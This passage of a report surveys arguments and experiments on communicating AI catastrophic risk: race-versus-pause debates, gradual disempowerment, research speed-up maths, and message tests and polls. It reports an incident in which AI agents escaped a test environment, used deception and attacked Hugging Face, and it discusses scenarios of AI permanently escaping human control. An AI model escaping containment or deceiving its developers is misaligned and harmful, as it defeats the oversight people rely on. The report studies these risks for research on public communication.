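Correcting the bias also helps only if the growth continues. If the quantity in the table stopped growing at 8 after a year, it would still be 8 after two years, and the straight-line prediction of 7 would be almost right.

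### The same threshold as a reason to race or to stop

People who agree that crossing a threshold in AI development would have lasting consequences can still want opposite policies. Some may argue for racing because "whoever gets there first wins", while others may argue for stopping because "no one can turn back".

Donald Trump has used the claim to argue for racing to build AI. Key4biz's *Più governance pubblica contro i rischi dell'AI, la ricerca*, an Italian news article, reports that he told the UN General Assembly that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and rejected what he called a globalist scheme to control AI. Alberto quotes a similar reply to Amodei's call for a slowdown, that "whoever wins AI wins". A rival can also see a proposal to slow down as a move in the race. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described Amodei's plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development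 and preserve American dominance.

The September paper could be used to argue for either stopping or hurrying. Chan and colleagues warn that superintelligent systems might permanently escape human control, which is a reason to stop. They also warn that an intelligence explosion could turn a modest lead into a decisive one, and that even the prospect of this could provoke conflict between states. But a government that is slightly ahead could see the chance of a decisive lead as a reason to hurry.

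Since October 2026, Amodei has combined the two arguments more openly. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". It also proposes laws, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI develops its successors by itself. Amodei presents the danger as something people can control, rejecting the image of rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster and saying that the right choices can make the risks very small.

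Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). He argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate. If talks fail because China is determined to race, he would resume research "as slowly as possible without losing to China".

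Amodei and Lifland both think that AI could become extremely dangerous soon. Their disagreement depends largely on how long it would take to make AI safe and whether China would agree to slow down. Someone who favours an all-out race may also differ on how likely the winner is to control the AI it built, since winning would be worthless without that control.

If a threshold message leaves out these points, listeners will make their own assumptions about them. Two people who both become more worried may then want opposite policies, with one asking their government to slow down and the other asking it to hurry. Researchers who measured only concern would count the message as equally successful with both. They could instead describe the same near and permanent threshold to all participants, tell only some of them that the winner of an AI race would probably lose control too, and then ask each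 participant which policy they prefer.

### Losing control without a threshold

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could also lose control of AI gradually, without a take-off. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, customers and soldiers. If AI takes over more of those roles, governments and companies will have less reason to respond to people. Each decision to replace people with AI can look sensible, and a company or country that refuses may fall behind its competitors. People could end up with little influence even if no AI system ever seizes power.

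Suppose that each year, institutions hand AI a tenth of the decisions that people still make. People would make 90% of decisions after one year, 48% after seven and less than 10% after 22. At some point they may no longer be able to take the decisions back, but because their share falls smoothly, no one could identify that point from these figures alone.

A threshold message would mislead here, because an audience waiting for a dramatic event would wait too long. A gradual message describes the danger better and implies that every decision people keep making themselves is worth something, but it may sound less urgent. The experiments with frozen lakes suggest that reporting slow change as a series of yes-or-no facts can make it noticeable. For AI, one such fact might be whether a person still checks every change before a company releases a new model.

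### Doubts about any take-off

Some researchers doubt that AI will take off. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's effects will unfold over decades, because organisations are slow to change how they work. Others point to obstacles inside AI research. Exame reports that Chan and colleagues themselves mention shortages of data and computing power, models that don't follow instructions, and training runs that last three months or more.

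A standard formula from computing shows why the last tasks to be automated matter so much:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − a) + a/s)

Here a is the share of the original work that AI does, measured by the time people would have needed, and s is how many times faster AI does it. The formula assumes that the tasks follow one another and that people do the rest at their usual pace. If AI works 100 times faster than people, the results are:

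| Share of the work AI does | How much faster research becomes |
|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times |
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 9 times |
| 99% | 50 times |
| 100% | 100 times |

Automating the first 90% of the work makes research nine times faster, and automating the last 10% makes it another 11 times faster. A sceptic can argue that the last tasks, such as deciding which questions are worth asking, will not be automated for decades. Someone who expects a take-off can argue that progress will look modest until shortly before those tasks are automated. Both can accept Anthropic's figure of 26%, which helps explain why CSET thinks new data may not settle the argument.

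Training time is another obstacle. According to Exame, Chan and colleagues estimate that AI progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half if nothing held it back. To keep up that pace, a three-month training run would have to deliver two and a half years of progress at today's rate. Otherwise, developers would have to shorten the runs or improve their models without new runs.

Ord doubts that growth could become infinite, but he also describes a neglected kind of growth that is faster than exponential and stays finite. Even if sceptics are right that a literal explosion is unlikely, progress could still be too fast for governments to keep up.

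## What tests of AI risk messages have found

Most tests of AI risk messages compare topics, such as extinction and unemployment, or tones, such as fear and hope. None of the tests described here compares sudden with gradual AI progress, or a permanent loss of control with a reversible one, and no published experiment has been found that does. The tests do offer some evidence on whether people take warnings of catastrophe seriously and what makes those warnings easier to believe.

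### Extinction ranked below jobs and children

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which of 18 messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. Three messages addressed each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk (mainly human extinction).

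They used a method called best-worst scaling, or MaxDiff. A respondent sees four of the messages, chosen at random, and picks the most and the least compelling. After 15 rounds, each respondent has seen each message about three times, and the sample as a whole has seen it about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times chosen as best − times chosen as worst) / times shown

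People pick an average message as best a quarter of the time and as worst a quarter of the time, so it scores zero. A message they pick as best 1,200 times and as worst 600 times out of 3,500 scores 0.17.

Messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to the next. Messages about existential risk had the lowest average and came last or second to last in most demographic groups. They did best among people aged 18 to 24, ranking fourth out of six.

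With only three messages per theme, one badly chosen message can lower a theme's average considerably. This happened to the mental health theme, where people disliked the message "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." Without that message, the theme's average score was about zero.

A high rank doesn't guarantee political action either. In separate focus groups, people cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected AI's threat to them with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain.

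Trippenbach and colleagues attribute the low rank of extinction partly to terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and existing worldview. On this account, the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* attracts attention but then leads people to dismiss the warning. They acknowledge having no direct evidence of this effect for AI. They also attribute the low rank to exponential growth bias and people's lack of personal experience with an AI takeover.

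### Why a ranking can't show that a message works

Best-worst scaling compares messages only with each other. A standard model of such choices gives the chance that someone picks message i as the best of four:

P(i) = e^(uᵢ) / (e^(u₁) + e^(u₂) + e^(u₃) + e^(u₄))

Here, u is how compelling the person finds a message. Adding the same amount to all four values multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by the same number, so the choices don't change. In the invented example below, the differences between messages are the same in both columns.

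| Message | Effect on signing a petition, if all the messages help | Effect, if none of them helps |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs | +9 points | 0 |
| Children | +7 points | −2 points |
| Weapons | +4 points | −5 points |
| Extinction | +1 point | −8 points |

If people choose according to the messages' effects, best-worst scaling produces the same ranking and the same gaps whether every message works better than no message or none does. Researchers need a group that reads nothing to tell these cases apart, and this test had no such group.

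The method also relies on people knowing what would influence them. In the tree-planting climate megastudy, members of the public could not predict which messages would lead to more planting.

Trippenbach and his co-authors work for the Seismic Foundation, the Centre for Future Generations and the agency Blue State, and they argue in their paper for mobilising the public to demand AI regulation. They also want governments to prevent catastrophic risks, so they had no obvious reason to want extinction to rank last. But they had already identified jobs and relationships, including children's, as promising themes in their own survey four months earlier. They did their fieldwork about nine months before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and the ranking may have changed since.

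### Headlines about catastrophe

Some critics of extinction warnings worry that talk of a speculative catastrophe distracts people from harms AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists from the University of Zurich, tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in total between February and June 2024. All participants were American except for 1,500 Britons in the second experiment.

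Hoes and Gilardi showed participants five news headlines with short lead texts, all about AI's existential risks, all about its immediate risks, or all about its benefits. A control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ between groups in content but not in style.

The table compares people who read about existential risks with the control group. "Capability" means the extent to which people thought AI would or could cause a harm.

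| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Difference | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability for existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability for existential harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability for immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability for immediate harm | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
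| Capability for immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |

The adjustment matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 predictions in advance. At the usual 5% level, three or four of 69 tests would look significant by chance.

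Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.25 points, about 6% of the length of the five-point scale. The only result that suggests the headlines distract people from immediate harms is a fall of 0.42 in the expected impact of those harms. That fall narrowly missed significance after the adjustment and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

In every group, people thought AI was less capable of causing existential harm than immediate harm, and that existential harm was less likely. This agrees with the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues. But the existential headlines did change beliefs compared with no headlines, so a theme can rank last and still have an effect.

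The change, though, was in a belief about AI. The experiments on climate thresholds found that people readily update their beliefs about a subject they have just read about, while their worry barely changes. Hoes and Gilardi also asked participants to support and sign a petition for responsible AI development, but the main text of their article does not report whether the headlines affected their responses.

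Very short messages seem to do little. In 2021, Bingaman and colleagues showed some Americans a sentence that included a warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity". Of those people, 55% supported developing AI, compared with 58% of people who read no such sentence and 59% who read a positive one.

A longer text may have a larger effect. In another experiment, in May 2024, researchers gave some of a national sample of 3,165 Americans a mock news article of about 400 words on either the benefits or the risks of AI. They concluded that the choice of article strongly influenced beliefs about AI and support for its development. But the article on risks covered everyday subjects such as jobs, health care and students who no longer learn to write, so the result may not hold for warnings of catastrophe.

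### Fear, hope and belief in regulation

Only one of these experiments, a master's dissertation at Oxford, measured whether people thought a remedy would work. It offers early evidence and took some of its questions from 2023 polls. The student randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to four groups. Three groups read an article explaining that AI was advancing rapidly and could cause catastrophe, either through misuse or by escaping human control. One version covered only the risks, another stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and a mixed version moved from fear to hope. The fourth group read nothing. Lightspeed Grants funded the study.

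| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| Perceived risk | Fear raised it most, then the mixed article, then hope |
| Support for a federal agency to regulate AI | All three articles raised it; hope had the highest average, but the three did not differ significantly |
| Support for a six-month pause | Fear raised it most |
| Plans to read or talk about AI risk | Fear and hope both raised them slightly |

The frightening article raised the share of people who called the risk "extremely high" from 2% to 9%, and cut the share who called it "extremely low" to a third of the control group's. But readers found it less credible than the other articles, which reduced its effect on perceived risk.

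With about 300 people per group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two articles only if the difference was about d = 0.23 or larger. A smaller difference could exist in either direction, so the experiment is not enough to conclude that hope wins more support for regulation than fear.

The hopeful article seems to have worked partly because its readers thought regulation would be more effective, and partly because they believed the article. The first reason matches the health research on assuring people that a remedy works. People who felt more fear supported regulation more, but feeling hopeful did not account for the article's success.

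Hopeful feelings reduced support for a pause. Someone who reads that safety work is going well has a reason to trust regulators, but also a reason to think a pause is unnecessary. How hopeful a campaign should sound therefore depends on which policy it wants.

The student warned that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The dissertation also used only one article for each tone, so any other difference between the articles could have produced the results. The student did not randomise the beliefs and feelings that the analysis treats as causes.

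### An audience before and after a talk

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports what the audience thought before and after an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares first spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned Soares and put counterarguments to him for 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

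About 180 people attended, and 89 answered both surveys. They estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 kept it the same.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
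|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times as likely if people tended to move upwards as if both directions were equally likely. This figure uses whichever tendency fits the data best, so it can never be evidence for "no tendency". A Bayes factor that gives every possible tendency equal weight is about 590, which is still very strong evidence. Only two experts moved, both downwards, and the same correction reduces their ratio from 4 to 1.3, which is very weak evidence.

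The audience's estimates rose, but the surveys can't show how much of the rise came from the arguments, because there was no control group, such as people who attended a talk on another subject. The answers were anonymous, but participants had just spent an hour with a speaker who hoped to convince them, and they could easily guess which way he wanted their estimates to move. People who found the event unconvincing may also have left without answering the second survey. If the 40 people who answered only the first survey had all kept their original estimates, the average rise would have been 4.4 points instead of 6.4. Soares, the speaker, is also a co-author of the analysis and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns of extinction from AI.

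The audience was also unusual. Before the talk, 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey.

The probability question assumed almost no intervention, so the answers can't show whether people came to see more value in acting. The share who strongly agreed that the risk should be a global priority rose from 73% to 85%, which gives no sign that the talk made people fatalistic.

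A smaller pilot, which Wilson describes in *Effective AI Outreach*, has the same weakness. He gave 100 people short explainers about AI risk. After a three-minute article on superintelligence, 52% said they were moderately or much more concerned, and 56% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. These people were judging their own change of mind just after reading an article meant to persuade them. Wilson argues for a mass movement on AI safety and presents the results as evidence that outreach works.

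### When a real incident replaces a warning

The research company Engagious held two rounds of focus groups, one before and one after a change in what people could be told about AI. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), separate groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women heard scripts about AI risk. In a dial test, participants turn a dial to show their reactions as they listen.

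In the first round, on 28 and 29 July, the script argued that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, on 13 and 20 August, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of the attack on Hugging Face, including how the agents escaped their test environment and used deception. Most participants had not heard of the attack. Many were horrified, and dangers that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible.

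Bayes' rule shows why an event might persuade people whom experts can't. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5% chance that AI could one day cause a catastrophe by itself. She suspects that executives would issue warnings to promote their products even if the danger were imaginary, so she considers a warning only 1.2 times as likely if the danger is real. The warning then raises her estimate to about 6%. Suppose she considers an attack like the one on Hugging Face four times as likely if the danger is real. News of the attack alone would raise her estimate from 5% to 17%. Another listener who also starts at 5%, but trusts the executives and considers their warning three times as likely if the danger is real, would reach 14% without any attack.

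Engagious did not randomise who heard which script, and focus groups are small. Its published summary gives neither the number of participants nor the name of a client. The second script also added an admission that AI risk sounds like Hollywood, and replaced the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that AI is dehumanising. News coverage of the attack had also grown between the rounds. The effect of the incident is therefore plausible but uncertain.

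Participants in the second round brought up *2001: A Space Odyssey*, *Terminator* and *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues worried that such stories make an AI takeover seem unserious, but people in these groups seem to have used them to make sense of a real event.

Google searches show a similar difference between statements and events. According to Trippenbach and colleagues, searches for "AI extinction" peaked in May 2023, when hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence warning about it, but were very low even then. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when newspapers reported that a 16-year-old had taken his own life after conversations with a chatbot. Search trends are volatile and don't show why people searched. The effect of such a story would also be hard to reproduce with any message.

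The attack on Hugging Face supports some parts of a threshold warning better than others. It shows that AI agents can act suddenly and against their developers' wishes, but not that a loss of control would be permanent, since OpenAI later contained the agents. A speaker who uses the attack to argue for a point of no return still has to explain why the next escape might end differently.

Belief in catastrophe may also matter less for policy support than campaigners expect. Whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks, participants in the first round supported all six policies Engagious described, including a "kill switch" for a crisis and a duty to report incidents. Conservatives accepted specific rules more readily than the idea of "more regulation".

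The doubts people expressed were mostly about whether regulation would work. Some liberals expected companies to ignore the rules or governments to enforce them badly, and one woman asked who was regulating the regulators. Some conservative men said nothing would make China restrain itself, although most of these men supported a binding international agreement. Participants also heard a script in favour of rapid AI development and did not believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. If other audiences are as sceptical, the promised benefits of AI will give them less reason to oppose delay than they give someone like Amodei.

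### How the alternatives change a majority

Polls regularly find that most Americans want to restrict AI, but the size of the majority depends on the wording. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows this unusually clearly. The institute designed and ran the poll itself, surveying 1,007 likely voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The poll's margin of error is 4.2 percentage points.

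| Question | Share who agreed or chose this | Share who disagreed or chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | 86% | 6% |
| Congress should address the risk of losing control of AI | 84% | 7% |
| Companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show control | 82% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards, or no regulation | 78% | 8% |
| Mandatory standards, or a temporary ban on more powerful AI | 66% | 21% |
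| A temporary ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| The federal government should test the most capable AI for national security risks | 59% | 23% |

Support for a ban on more powerful AI systems until research proved them safe was 63% when the alternative was no regulation, and 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. Support for a ban on local data centres also fell, with identical wording, from 57% when the alternative was data centres with no AI rules to 38% when the alternative included AI rules.

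82% of voters agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they control it, although only 21% preferred the temporary ban to standards. If everyone answered both questions, at least 48% agreed with the statement and still chose standards over a ban. The two questions cover different systems, since AI can be more powerful than today's without being smarter than humans. But the statement was also presented without an alternative or a drawback, and people tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements in surveys. The AI Policy Institute acknowledges that the size of the majority depends on the question, and stresses that oversight won in every version.

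The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted in September and October 2025. In a widely quoted result, 64% said that nobody should develop superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or that nobody should ever develop it. Only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. The 64% combines people who want a permanent prohibition with people who would accept superhuman AI under the right conditions, and some of the second group might choose mandatory standards if offered that option. The institute favours a prohibition, and it described expert-level and superhuman AI to respondents before asking for their views.

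People express less opposition when asked about AI in general. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (July 2026) found that 49.5% of Americans disagreed that it would be wrong to create AI whatever its benefits, and 35.6% agreed that its potential benefits would make it irresponsible not to create it. AI in general includes translation and medical imaging, so the same people could consistently oppose superhuman AI.

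The Future of Life Institute also asked people to rate reasons not to develop advanced AI. The reasons with the most support were human extinction, people becoming enfeebled, and the concentration of power. Two weeks later, existential risk came last in the test by Trippenbach and colleagues. These results are compatible, because people can consider extinction the best reason not to build superhuman AI and still be more likely to contact a politician about their job. The institute's respondents had also just read about superhuman AI, so extinction was a more natural subject for them than for people given a list that included jobs and children.

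### The missing comparison

Researchers seem to have varied only one of the four claims a threshold warning can contain, nearness, in messages about AI. Choi (2023) found that people perceived greater risks when a text placed the effects of AI in the near future rather than further away. Their perception of the benefits did not change. This supports the idea that short timescales raise concern, but a text can describe effects as near without mentioning a threshold.

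The tests also concentrate on some outcomes and neglect others.

| Test | What it compared | Concern or belief in the risk | Belief that a remedy works | Policy support | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Six themes, with each other | No | No | No | People's own predictions |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Three sets of headlines and none | Yes | No | Yes, in one experiment | Petition, without a result in the main text |
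| Oxford dissertation | Fear, hope, a mixture and no article | Yes | Yes | Yes | Intentions only |
| Kestin and Soares | Before and after a talk | Yes | No | Only as a global priority | No |
| Engagious | Two scripts, in different weeks | Yes | Only in discussion | Yes | No |
| AI Policy Institute | Policies with different alternatives | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Researchers could adapt the four-version test suggested for climate messages to AI, using texts such as these invented ones:

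| | Control can be regained | Control is lost for good |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual | "Over ten years, AI could take over most important decisions. People could take them back." | "Over ten years, AI could take over most important decisions. People could never take them back." |
| Sudden | "Within weeks, AI could take over most important decisions. People could take them back." | "Within weeks, AI could take over most important decisions. People could never take them back." |

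A study with about 3,100 participants, half reading a sudden version and half a gradual one, would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.1 from suddenness. The same participants could be used to test the effect of permanence. Testing whether the two together add a further 0.1 to the sum of their separate effects would take about 12,500 people, because that estimate compares two differences and is less precise. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 10,800 people for their three experiments, so a study of this size is feasible.

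Participants would then rate how worried they were and how likely they thought the loss of control would be with and without a specific law. Finally, they would get the chance to write to their representative about it. A fifth group would read nothing, to test whether any of the four versions is better than no message.
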